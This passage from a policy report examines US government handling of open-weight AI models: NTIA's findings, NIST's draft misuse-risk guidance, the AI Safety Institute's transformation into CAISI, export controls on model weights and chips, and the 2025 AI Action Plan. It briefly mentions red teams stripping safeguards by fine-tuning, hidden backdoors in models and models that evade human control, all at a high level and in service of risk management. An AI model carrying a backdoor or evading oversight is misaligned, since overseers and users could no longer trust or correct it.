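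Option A would restrict open weights and access to closed models for specific classes of model. Option B would restrict specific materials, and option C would put security controls on fine-tuning closed models through an API. Officials would consider A or B if someone with a relevant master's degree could make the weapon from materials that a specialty supplier sells without legal restrictions.

Restricting weights is a possible response in 11 of the grid's 16 cells. In two of them it is the only one, because the materials are already so heavily regulated that little is left to tighten. NTIA presented the grid as an illustration and left the real thresholds to specialists, so it never committed the government to intervening at a specific point.

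### The problem of irreversible release

Alan Davidson, who ran NTIA, told reporters that the findings reflected a more balanced view than the fears of a year earlier, according to PBS's *White House says no need to restrict open source AI for now*. Mozilla's *NTIA Affirms the Importance of Openness in AI* welcomed the decision against immediate restrictions. Tech Policy Press' *NTIA's balanced approach supporting open foundation models while tackling AI misuse* argued that NTIA had done more than wait and see, because it had also called for investment in the staff and infrastructure to evaluate risks. Some advocates of open models had hoped for stronger support. From the New World's *Doomsday Isn’t Coming, But Politicization Might Be* said that NTIA had picked the middle of three options, as agencies usually do, and had passed over full support for models that could extend American influence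 abroad.

Critics of monitoring object that nobody can recall published weights, so a government that waits for proof of harm may get that proof too late. NTIA conceded most of this, accepting that an ability may be impossible to remove from circulation once it appears in an open model, and that restrictions work best before that happens.

MIRI also thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to cause a catastrophe, so its disagreement with NTIA was mainly about who should bear the burden of proof for later models. MIRI's rule would require developers to have good grounds for confidence in a model's safety before publishing it, while NTIA left them free to publish until the government had good grounds to stop them. Hyperdimensional defended NTIA's default, arguing that limits on open models would require far-reaching government control over how people use computers.

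To deal with the problem of timing, NTIA proposed watching closed models for early warnings. This works only if officials can test a closed model, recognize the danger and bring a restriction into force before an open model catches up. A lag of a year and a half might give them enough time. GLM-5.2's lag on narrow hacking tasks was four months, which is probably too short for ordinary rulemaking, since BIS needed more than ten months after Order 14110 just to propose its reporting rule. An interim final rule or an order to a single company could be faster, but only if officials had settled the threshold and the response in advance. That makes the portfolio the most important part of NTIA's program. Watching closed models also gives no warning of an ability that appears first in an open model.

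A restriction also works only if the US can enforce it against the developer. In 2024 American companies made many of the best open models, so a federal rule could have kept some of them from being released. It would not stop a Chinese company from publishing weights in China. NTIA foresaw this when it wrote that restrictions would depend heavily on agreement among countries. Chinese companies now lead in open models, so the option to restrict weights later, which NTIA wanted to preserve, has become much less useful.

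### What became of the advice

The recommendation not to restrict open weights has lasted under both administrations. Even the export controls that BIS issued in January 2025 applied only to closed models.

The government began some of the evidence-gathering, then dropped part of it. The duty to report large training runs ended when Order 14110 was revoked. Work on testing standards got further. The AI Safety Institute sought comments on a second draft of its misuse guidance in a notice dated January 15, 2025, listed in Justia's *National Institute of Standards and Technology 2025* (2025). The institute's successor, CAISI, has since tested Chinese open models. These tests help measure the gap between open and closed models, but only after the weights have been released.

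It is unclear whether any agency built the portfolio of indicators and thresholds. NTIA had addressed most of its recommendations to "the federal government", without making one agency responsible or setting a deadline. In Order 14179, Trump then told agency heads to suspend, revise or rescind actions under Order 14110 that conflicted with the new policy, and to grant exemptions in the meantime (according to the text on CounselStack). NTIA's report imposed no duties to suspend, but an agency that had not started on the portfolio by then had little reason to begin.

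Testing before release returned in June 2026 as a voluntary review under Order 14409. A classified benchmark determines which models qualify, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. For closed models, the review could provide the early warning that NTIA wanted. The reported exemption for open models goes against NTIA's advice to test models before developers publish the weights, when the results could still affect that decision.

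In July 2025 the Action Plan moved federal policy to the third option, promotion, and gave NTIA a part in it.

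## NIST's draft guidance on managing misuse risk

In July 2024, the same month as NTIA's report to the government, the U.S. AI Safety Institute published draft advice for the companies that decide whether to release a model's weights. The institute, like NTIA, was part of the Commerce Department. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1) covers the risk that someone will deliberately use a model to cause harm, such as by building weapons, attacking computer systems, or making sexual images of children or nonconsensual sexual images of real people. It does not cover accidents, bias or factual errors.

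According to the EA Crux Project, a wiki, the Biden administration announced the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in the fall of 2023, around the time of Executive Order 14110, and placed it inside NIST. The order required Commerce to write guidelines for testing dual-use foundation models and managing their risks. NIST presented the draft as voluntary best practices, but a final version might have had some indirect force through the order's reporting requirement.

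The draft uses the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, so it has the same gap as NTIA's study. It covers sexual abuse images but not the small image generators that people were using to make them. The draft acknowledges in a footnote that smaller, specialized models can also be misused.

### The seven objectives

The U.S. AI Safety Institute revised *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* in January 2025. The second draft keeps seven objectives, with some new wording. Under each, it suggests practices and the records that would show a company had followed them.

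| Objective | What the developer does | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify potential misuse risk | Forecasts the model's abilities from similar models already in use, describes who might misuse it and how, and estimates the likelihood and size of the harm | The models it used for comparison, a list of threats, and a risk assessment for each |
| 2. Plan to manage misuse risk | Matches each worrying ability to protective measures, and budgets time and staff for them | How it chose the measures, and what it will do if they prove inadequate |
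| 3. Protect the model from unauthorized access (if necessary) | Estimates what a thief or disloyal employee could do with the model, and secures it accordingly | Results of security tests and a summary of protections |
| 4. Measure misuse risk | Tests for dangerous abilities before release, and has a red team attack the safeguards | Test methods in enough detail for others to repeat them, the results, and the red team's goal, skills, time and access |
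| 5. Mitigate misuse risk before deployments | Adds safeguards, estimates the remaining risk, and chooses a form of release or delays it | The access that each form of release gives, and why the company judged the risk acceptable |
| 6. Monitor and respond to misuse | Watches for misuse, responds to incidents, rewards people who find flaws, and promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith | Its monitoring methods, its response process, and its policies for outside researchers |
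| 7. Disclose misuse risk management practices | Publishes regular reports and shares verified incidents with other developers and incident databases | The public report, who receives further information, and how it reports incidents |

Under NIST's draft guidance, a company can use practices other than the recommended ones if it explains why they work at least as well. It can also limit who sees sensitive records, for instance to national security authorities.

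### A release decision, step by step

Suppose an American company is planning a 100-billion-parameter model that will be good at programming, and wants to publish the weights. Under the second draft, before training begins, the company collects evidence on widely used models with similar abilities, which the draft calls proxy models. It looks at how useful they are for hacking, how often people have misused them, and how well their safeguards have worked. It might also invite outside experts to try partly trained versions of its own model.

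The company then writes threat profiles. One might describe a criminal gang that can program but has no experience finding new software flaws. To extort a business, the gang has to find a flaw, write code that exploits it, enter the network, spread through it and demand payment. The company notes which of these steps the model could make easier. A hostile government's hackers need a separate profile, since they might use the same ability differently.

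For each threat profile, the company estimates how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. If a gang already has free hacking tools and other models, for example, the company considers only what the new model would add. It then plans safeguards and decides in advance what to do if they fail.

The draft advises against developing a model whose safety depends on secrecy until the developer has sufficiently reduced the risk of theft. Security matters even for a company that hopes to publish its model, because a thief could leak the weights before the company has decided whether publishing is safe. Until then, the company should protect the model as if it would stay closed.

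A company can start with inexpensive tests. If the model cannot spot security flaws in short pieces of code, it probably cannot find them in real software either. If it passes, the company moves on to harder tests, such as "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to break into a test computer. The company can compare the model's score with a proxy model's to estimate which would be more useful to an attacker. In an uplift study, people attempt a hacking task with the model's help, which is closer to how a gang would use it. Testers should get the best performance they can out of the model, using better prompts, extra software and fine-tuning, because attackers may do the same. If an attacker could put in more effort than the testers did, the company must account for that when interpreting the results.

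The red team tests the safeguards at different levels of access, from an API to possession of the weights, and looks for the lowest level at which it can reach its goal. This is the most useful step for a company considering open release. If the team fails through the API, where filters catch its requests, but succeeds after fine-tuning a copy of the weights, the company has evidence that it can manage the risk of selling API access but not the risk of publishing the weights.

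The company's release decision follows from these results. If the model adds little to what attackers already have, the company can publish the weights and record its reasons. If it adds a lot and only API access has proved safe, the company can start with an API and delay publishing the weights. Meanwhile, it could give cybersecurity professionals early access so that they can fix flaws. If the red team can misuse the model through the API too, the company should improve the safeguards, restrict access further or delay the release. The draft also suggests leaving a margin of safety, since people will keep finding new ways to misuse a model after its release. It suggests a larger margin where the possible harm is more severe or less certain.

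Users in an API trial cannot freely retrain the model, so a good safety record during the trial is weak evidence about what people will do with the weights.

The draft also gives no test score at which a company should keep the weights private. Each company sets its own tolerance for risk, so two companies with identical results could reach opposite decisions. Comparing new models with existing tools does not prevent danger from building up over time. If ten companies publish models one after another, each slightly better at hacking than the last, every company can truthfully report a small added risk, even though the tenth model may be far more dangerous than anything available before the first.

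### What a developer can no longer do after publication

Much of the sixth objective assumes that the developer runs the model for its users. Publication changes what it can do:

| Measure | Model available only through an API | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor use | The developer can scan requests and answers | It cannot see what people run on their own machines |
| Block harmful requests | It can add filters around the model | Users can run the model without them |
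| Ban accounts | It can cut off an abusive user | A user with a copy needs no account |
| Improve safeguards | It can update the model for everyone | Only people who choose the new version get the change |
| Roll back or withdraw the model | It can restore an earlier version or end access | Existing copies keep working |

A developer that also sells access to the same model through its own API can still use all these measures there, but an abusive user can switch to a private copy.

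In its first draft, the institute acknowledged that sharing weights can "significantly limit options to monitor for misuse" and to respond to it. It told developers to consider other ways of detecting patterns of harm, without naming any, and to plan how incidents would affect their future releases. The second draft is a little more specific. It recommends a channel through which developers of open models can learn of misuse, and cooperation with hosting platforms against modified versions meant to cause harm.

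More of the protection therefore has to be in place before publication. A developer can remove dangerous material from the training data, or use training methods that make safeguards harder to remove by fine-tuning. The institute cautioned that such measures vary widely in effectiveness and that developers should have evidence before relying on them. Other protections don't depend on controlling the model. Companies can fix vulnerable software, and firms that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences. Rewards for reporting flaws remain useful, mostly because the developer can apply what it learns to its next model.

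### From the first draft to the second

More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented on the first draft, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The SIIA, a software industry association, objected that the draft treated all dual-use models alike. It wanted the institute to label practices as "aspirational" if they did not yet have technical guidance for carrying them out. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) praised the effort but asked for a system for reporting incidents after release, and for attention to misuse that spreads through networks of interacting AI systems. The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open models, sent detailed comments in September 2024 and later wrote that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations.

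In its announcement, NIST listed marginal risk and open models among the main changes in the second draft. The first draft already recommended that developers compare a model's help with that of other tools. The second made this comparison part of its scope by stating that the guidance applies to the additional or novel risk a model introduces. NTIA's test of marginal risk also compared the danger of publishing the weights with that of keeping them closed. Under the NIST draft, developers make that comparison only when they consider how much access each form of release would give.

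The second draft changes the guidance for open models in several places. It adds the words "if necessary" to the objective on protecting a model from theft, so a developer need not guard the weights of a low-risk model it plans to release. It also adds that how developers carry out the practices may vary with their size and resources. The first draft told developers to consider when it was appropriate to make weights widely available, while the second suggests releasing a model in stages, starting with an API. The main text no longer explicitly warns that publishing weights limits monitoring, though a table in an appendix still says that developers have few ways to reverse publication.

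Other edits weakened the advice for all developers, open or closed. The first draft told companies to define a level of risk they considered unacceptable, with a threshold for each threat. The second drops that practice and tells them to match a model's abilities to protective measures, taking their risk tolerance into account. The first draft's practice on deployment began "Only pursue deployments where misuse risk is adequately managed", while the second draft's version recommends adopting "appropriate deployment strategies". If the risk remained too high, the first draft told companies to consider modifying, delaying or canceling a release, and the second mentions only modifying or delaying it. The first also told developers to rely on meaningfully independent outside red teams, whereas the second lists independence as one factor in choosing a team. These changes give companies more room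 for judgment, which suits a field with immature tests, but they also make it harder for an outsider to say that a company has not followed the guidance.

The first draft said that other organizations mattered but were not its focus. The second gives roles to eight groups, including cloud providers, model hosting platforms, people who adapt models, app stores, outside auditors and government agencies. For open models, the hosting platforms and adapters matter most. A platform can ban harmful uses in its terms of service and look for signs of misuse. A company that fine-tunes a published model can start from the original developer's risk information, then test and protect its own version. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) welcomed this expansion. The added roles address some of the risks that remain after a model is published, but not the risk that someone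 removes its safeguards and runs it privately.

The second draft also adds three appendices. One describes ways to measure misuse risk, from multiple-choice questions to laboratory experiments, and was the source of the hacking tests in the example above. Another applies the guidance to chemical and biological weapons, and the third to cyberattacks. The chemical and biological appendix divides the work between developers, who know what their models can do, and the government, which has secret information about possible attackers. It says detailed threat profiles are mainly necessary when a model may go beyond the abilities already available to malicious actors. In other cases, comparing the model with a proxy model is usually enough. That would spare many open-model developers much work, as long as their models trail others that are already public.

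### No final version

An AISI official had expected to issue the final document by the end of 2024, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. The institute instead published the second draft on January 15, 2025, five days before President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110. NIST still accepted comments until March 15, including one from the Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), a civil liberties group.

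NIST does not appear to have finished the guidance. Its list of the institute's work, which runs to at least April 2026, has no final version of NIST AI 800-1. The list does include two later documents in the same series, NIST AI 800-3 on the statistics of model evaluations and NIST AI 800-4 on monitoring systems after deployment. *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024), updated in March 2026, still describes the guidance as a draft.

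NIST could legally continue work on the guidance after Trump revoked the order. Both drafts also cite the National AI Initiative Act, which the revocation left in place, and NIST can publish voluntary advice without an executive order. Developers can still follow the second draft, though no federal requirement now depends on it.

### From AISI to CAISI

On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which stayed within NIST. SSTI, an organization that follows science and technology policy, reported that Commerce had also adjusted the center's priorities and made it the industry's main government contact for testing and joint research. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie's article for an advocacy group, described the center as continuing the institute's core mission under a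 new name.

That is largely true of the center's methods. It still writes guidelines, tests models and makes voluntary agreements with developers, as AISI had done with Anthropic and OpenAI. Its purposes have changed more. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a page that uses the center's current name, lists the following tasks:

- developing guidelines on security and helping industry write voluntary standards;
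- leading unclassified tests for national security risks, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons;
- comparing American systems with those of adversaries and following the spread of foreign systems;
- looking for security flaws, hidden backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems;
- coordinating evaluations with other agencies, including the Defense Department and the intelligence community;
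- opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

The work on foreign systems gives the center a direct interest in open weights, and its published tests of Chinese models are part of that work. Opposing foreign regulation is an odd task for a testing body, because it gives the center a stake in reassuring findings about American products. The list omits sexual abuse images, which both drafts covered and which are as demonstrable as any harm from AI. It also omits models that evade human control, one of the dangers in Order 14110's definition.

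Guidelines remain on the list, so the center could in principle finish NIST AI 800-1. Its newer work leans toward standards that companies write themselves. Under a program for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), NIST and the center promote industry-led technical standards, open-source protocols and security research.

On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). By October 12, CAISI had been renamed again, to CAISSI, presumably because of the order.

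The center has had trouble keeping a leader. In April 2026 it lost a new director within days of hiring him, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). ABC News put the center's funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and reported in November that the center had stopped publishing its research. In August, members of Congress had begun asking why it had stopped.

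It is also becoming less clear who is in charge of the center. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to the heads of OSTP and the national cyber office. Two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress the center's findings, while others expect it to gain influence and perhaps funding.

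On June 25, 2026, the House science committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write the center into law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

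## Export controls on model weights

NIST's guidance is voluntary, but knowingly violating export law is a crime. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorizes the president to control exports, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers most of those controls. BIS keeps a list of sensitive goods, software and technology, each with a classification number, and exporters need a license to send a listed item to certain places or people. An export can also happen inside the United States. If an American company shows controlled technology to a foreign engineer in its Ohio office, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to the engineer's country.

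### Why published weights are outside the rules

BIS's Export Administration Regulations mostly do not apply to published technology and software. Under Section 734.7, technology or software is published once the public can obtain it without restrictions on sharing it further, and posting it on an open website is enough. Weights that anyone may download and share therefore count as published, but sending weights abroad can still require a license if the developer gives them only to vetted researchers.

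Export licenses let officials decide who receives an item, which they cannot do once anyone can download it. Just Security's *Blanket Bans on Software Exports Are Not the Solution* argues that controls on open models would require developers to check every user's identity. That would end open access and do little about misuse inside the United States.

The exclusion has limits. An American who helps a foreign weapons program adapt a public model may still need a license, because the regulations also cover some kinds of assistance. BIS has also made exceptions to the exclusion for certain encryption software and for files for 3D-printing guns. It could try to add one for model weights, but would probably face a First Amendment challenge. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends building First Amendment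 protections into any licensing system either way.

### The control on closed weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first put model weights on its control list in January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, mostly concerns chips, but it also created entry 4E091 for the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more, including any fine-tuning. BIS thought controlling models below that threshold would achieve nothing because they were already stored around the world and available from foreign companies.

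A company needed a license to send the listed weights to any country. BIS would normally refuse unless the recipient had its headquarters in the United States or one of 18 partners, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan. But recipients headquartered there could receive the weights without a license if they stored them securely. The rule, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), required the weights to be on machines that no other organization used. The company also had to limit how fast data could leave through any connection to those machines. If someone could still have extracted the weights within six months, the connection had to be a narrow, well-secured API.

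The rule also covered closed models trained abroad if their developers had used chips or servers subject to American export law. It placed no new restrictions on using a model through an API, and it exempted permanent employees of any nationality at companies from the United States and the 18 partners.

BIS left open weights out of the rule altogether. It knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones. It also thought the benefits of open models outweighed their risks "for now", and mentioned small companies that had built leading translation software on them. The White House promised in *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the rule would not "in any way inhibit" the publication of open weights.

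Under the rule, an American company that had trained a closed model with 2 × 10^26 operations would have needed a license to send the weights to one bank in Brazil, and BIS would probably have refused. But the company could have posted the same weights online without a license, where anyone, including the bank and the Chinese army, could download them. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a forum post, criticizes the rule for this gap. The gap did little harm in early 2025, when Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open models, was well below the threshold, but it would have mattered more as open models grew.

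### How an open release could free a closed model

In a note to 4E091, BIS also exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best published model. It reasoned that no one would bother to steal a closed model when a better one was free to download. The AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy were to work out the threshold from widely used benchmarks. Developers could classify their own models or ask BIS to do it.

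A hypothetical closed model, Aster, is trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations. At first, matching the best open model takes only 5 × 10^25 operations, so the ordinary threshold of 10^26 applies and Aster's weights need a license. Then another company releases an open-weight model, Birch, and officials calculate that matching it takes 2 × 10^26 operations. Aster used fewer than that, so its developer can now send the weights to the Brazilian bank without a license, even though neither Aster nor the text of the rule has changed. A closed model trained with 4 × 10^26 operations would still need a license.

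Birch's release would also let companies add more training to an open model and still export the new version, even if they kept it private. The limit on added training was 2 × 10^25 operations, or 25% of the number in the note if that was higher. With Birch as the best open model, the limit would rise to 5 × 10^25.

It made no difference who published Birch. A Chinese laboratory could have loosened the controls on American companies by releasing a good enough model.

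BIS described the test as exempting closed models "less powerful" than the best open one, but the note more crudely compared the number of operations used to train them. If Aster's developer had been unusually efficient, Aster might have been better than Birch and still been exempt. Broad benchmarks are also a poor guide to particular dangers, because two models can have similar average scores even though one is much more useful to someone designing a pathogen.

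### A withdrawal that took 18 months

On May 13, 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule, two days before companies would have had to comply with most of it. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, had told enforcement staff not to apply the rule, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. Commerce called the Biden policy "ill-conceived and counterproductive", and industry and American allies had protested against it.

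4E091 stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations because a press release cannot repeal a regulation. BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, then withdrew it on March 13, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In May, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, concluded in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act to the Rescission* (2026) that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect. It also found that the promise not to enforce it was itself a rule, which Commerce had to submit to Congress. Commerce had argued that it was only telling the public how it would use its discretion.

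BIS finally deleted 4E091 on November 19, 2026, in a rule about chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### The June 2026 directive to Anthropic

While 4E091 was still in the regulations, Commerce imposed much broader restrictions on a single company. It issued a directive to Anthropic on June 12, 2026, ten days after President Trump's order on voluntary reviews of new models. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) reports that the license requirement for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The Diffusion Rule had not restricted API users or most such employees.

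Anthropic shut the models down for everyone because the directive depended on nationality rather than location. A website can block most visitors from a country by checking where they connect from, but that does not reveal whether a customer in Chicago is a foreign citizen.

Commerce lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards. Cody takes this as a sign that the restriction was hard to sustain while similar abilities were available elsewhere. That may be right, but Commerce may instead have wanted the safeguards and dropped the restriction once it had them. *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats the episode as an example of an old problem, in which too little control helps adversaries and too much does damage that is just as serious but harder to explain.

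It is also doubtful whether using a hosted model is an export, a question the *Harvard Law Review*'s blog took up that month. A customer who queries Fable 5 receives text, while the weights stay on servers Anthropic controls. In a 2009 advisory opinion, BIS treated the sale of computing power over the internet as a service outside its regulations, and access to a hosted model looks similar.

The best argument on the other side comes from deemed exports. If an engineer who explains a controlled design to a foreign colleague has exported it, a company whose model gives a foreign user the same explanation may have exported it too. This argument works for particular answers but is harder to apply to every foreigner's use of a model, since most people's questions have nothing to do with controlled technology.

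The Diffusion Rule's conditions for foreign data centers allowed API access unless the government put equivalent restrictions on computers in the United States. BIS evidently thought such restrictions were possible, but it did not explain what law would support them.

Commerce could not have done the same to an open model. The developer could not have withdrawn copies that people already had, and the export regulations do not cover published files.

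Export law can cover an American developer's unpublished weights, so Commerce could require a license to send them to a foreigner. It is unclear whether Commerce could use the same power to stop the developer from publishing them, and a court might see such a ban as a restraint on speech.

The directive also gave foreign customers a reason to prefer open models. A Spanish hospital that relied on Fable 5 would have lost access to it overnight, but it could have kept using GLM-5.2 on its own machines.

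### Chips as a control point

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of their weights when they publish them. This argument supports controls at earlier stages, especially on the chips that developers need for training. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control frameworks*, gives another reason to focus on chips, arguing that export controls on software and data have historically worked far less well than controls on physical goods. Weights can cross a border in a moment, but the thousands of chips needed for a large training run have to be shipped.

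The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in data centers elsewhere. Under a BIS rule of November 2026, an exporter needs a license if it knows that a data center will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo. BIS's stated aim, quoted by Johnson, is to make it harder for these companies to train advanced models on American chips.

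Morrison Foerster notes that the rule also applies when a data center takes on such customers after the chips have arrived. Data centers that already serve them have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". BIS now also requires licenses for chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because it fears that dealers will divert the chips. Many American-owned buyers are exempt from this requirement.

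The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them. At full speed with 16-bit numbers, a cluster of that size performs 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second. It would need about a year and seven months to repeat the training of Llama 3.1 405B, and more than four years to reach 10^26 operations.

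The limit is low enough to obstruct large training runs. A Chinese company could try to stay under it by renting from several data centers, but BIS adds together the capacity of sites that are linked to work as one.

The rule fits Khawam's argument well in that it takes effect before there are any weights to publish and does not require officials to guess whether the developer plans to publish them. But it does not affect models already in circulation or stop Chinese companies from training on Chinese chips. A company could also do a good deal of fine-tuning or distillation below the threshold. Enforcement depends on what exporters know about their customers' customers, and shell companies can hide that information.

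Earlier chip controls have not had encouraging results either. After four years of them, Chinese companies make the most capable open-weight models. Defenders can reply that these models would be even better without the controls, or that the earlier controls left a gap for rented chips, which BIS has only now closed. It is too early to judge the new rule, since it is a few weeks old and BIS is taking comments on it until January 19, 2027.

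The rule may even encourage open releases. Companies need chips to run models for customers as well as to train them. A Chinese developer that cannot rent enough chips to serve its customers can publish its weights and let users find their own chips to run the model.

Some officials suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. There have also been proposals to put the models' developers on the Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies named on it. Neither approach is well suited to keeping Chinese weights out of American companies, because export law mainly governs what leaves the United States.

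## The 2025 AI Action Plan and its case for American open models

The export rule of January 2025 did not restrict published weights. On July 23, 2025, the White House said in *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* that the country needed leading open models of its own and that the government should help create the conditions for them.

### From revocation to a new policy

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, along with 77 other Biden-era orders and memoranda. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) opens with complaints about diversity programs, the border and climate regulation, but gives no specific reason for revoking the AI order. Trump's campaign platform had said the order imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI development, according to Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*.

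Three days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). The order makes it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". It gave Trump's advisers on science, on AI and crypto, and on national security 180 days to write a plan for achieving this. It also gave OMB 60 days to revise the Biden administration's rules on how agencies use and buy AI. The order does not mention open models.

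The revocation made little immediate difference to companies that published weights. BIS had never finished its reporting rule, and NTIA had advised against restrictions. In the Action Plan, the White House later objected to what Order 14110 might have led to, saying it had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime".

### DeepSeek R1 and the public consultation

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasons through a problem before answering. Six months earlier, NTIA had considered the danger that China's military would use American open models. R1 drew attention instead to the possibility that the rest of the world, including American start-ups, would build on Chinese models.

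OSTP was then asking the public what the action plan should contain. It took comments until March 15 and published more than 10,000 of them in April, according to the White House (2025). NTIA had received 332 for its study of open weights, but OSTP's larger total is little evidence of public opinion on open weights. IAPP's *AI in every home*, an analysis from an association of privacy professionals, counted 755 comments from organizations and found that nearly all of the more than 9,000 individuals who commented were worried about copyright.

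Several AI companies used R1 to support their requests. OpenAI (2025) said the model was no better than several American ones, but took it as a sign that the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing". Although OpenAI sells closed models, it called the choice between open and closed a false one and wanted American open models to be readily available in friendly countries. It suggested that controls on weights, "if any", should protect American companies' intellectual property without holding back the use of their models abroad.

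Meta, which published its Llama models, spent most of its submission on open models. It warned that export controls on them would let companies like DeepSeek set the standard the world builds on. Anthropic had tested DeepSeek's R1 and found that it answered most questions about biological weapons, even when the questioner's bad intentions were obvious. Anthropic did not think R1 was itself a national security threat, but wanted the government to be able to test such models quickly once they appeared online. Platformer, which quotes both submissions, observed that OpenAI and Meta were using DeepSeek to justify policies they had sought before DeepSeek became widely known.

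Other respondents wanted public support for open development. The AI Alliance asked the administration to prioritize open models in government, and Ai2 (2025), a non-profit research institute, asked it to fund open work at several types of institution. Stanford HAI (2025) put open innovation first among four priorities. IBM argued that faster open development would bring more benefits than security risks, according to Washington Technology's *National AI Action plan should expand open-source offerings, respondents say* (2025).

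Hugging Face (2025), which runs the most widely used site for sharing models, wanted the government to reserve some publicly funded computing for open projects. It also warned that publishers were selling training data to closed-model companies in deals worth hundreds of millions of dollars, which small open developers could not match.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, supported open models, except those with abilities in areas such as hacking or biotechnology that strongly favor attackers, which it thought would have to be kept from adversaries. IFP reported that users had downloaded Meta's open models from Hugging Face about 30 million times in a month, and DeepSeek's about 15 million times. IFP argued that it is difficult to help American open models in particular, because most users can switch models easily and public goods such as open datasets also help foreign developers.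 It therefore proposed cash prizes open only to Americans, and free or subsidized hosting for American open models on the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR).

It is hard to tell how much R1 influenced the plan. The section on open models doesn't mention DeepSeek or China, though the White House's hope that open models will become global standards is close to Meta's argument. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, counted support for open models among the many ideas that the White House took from prominent respondents.

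### The argument for open models

The section "Encourage Open-Source and Open-Weight AI", which AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces, begins with the practical benefits of open models. Start-ups can adapt them without depending on a closed provider, and businesses and governments can use them on sensitive data that they cannot send to an outside company. Hugging Face had similarly said that, for the most sensitive work, an organization can run downloaded weights on computers disconnected from outside networks.

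The White House also called open models essential for academic research, because rigorous experiments often need a model's weights and training data. This reasoning supports fully open models, which come with their training data, more than open-weight ones. Interconnects had called for government help specifically for fully open models, arguing that without good ones, academics could have plenty of computing power but only outdated models to study.

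None of these benefits depends on where a model comes from. A hospital that runs a Chinese model on its own servers keeps its records as private as it would with an American one. According to Interconnects, most start-ups using open models in mid-2025 were already relying on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, while larger firms were more hesitant about Chinese models.

The case for American models rests on the plan's remaining claim, that open models could become worldwide standards in research and parts of business and therefore have "geostrategic value". IFP's submission offers some support for this. Governments and large organizations spend a long time evaluating and negotiating before they adopt a model, so they may keep their first choice for years. A model may also contain a backdoor, a hidden change that makes it misbehave under certain conditions, and nobody has a reliable way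 to find one. A power company might therefore reasonably prefer a supplier from its own country or an allied one. The argument is weaker for an ordinary software start-up, which can easily replace one model with another.

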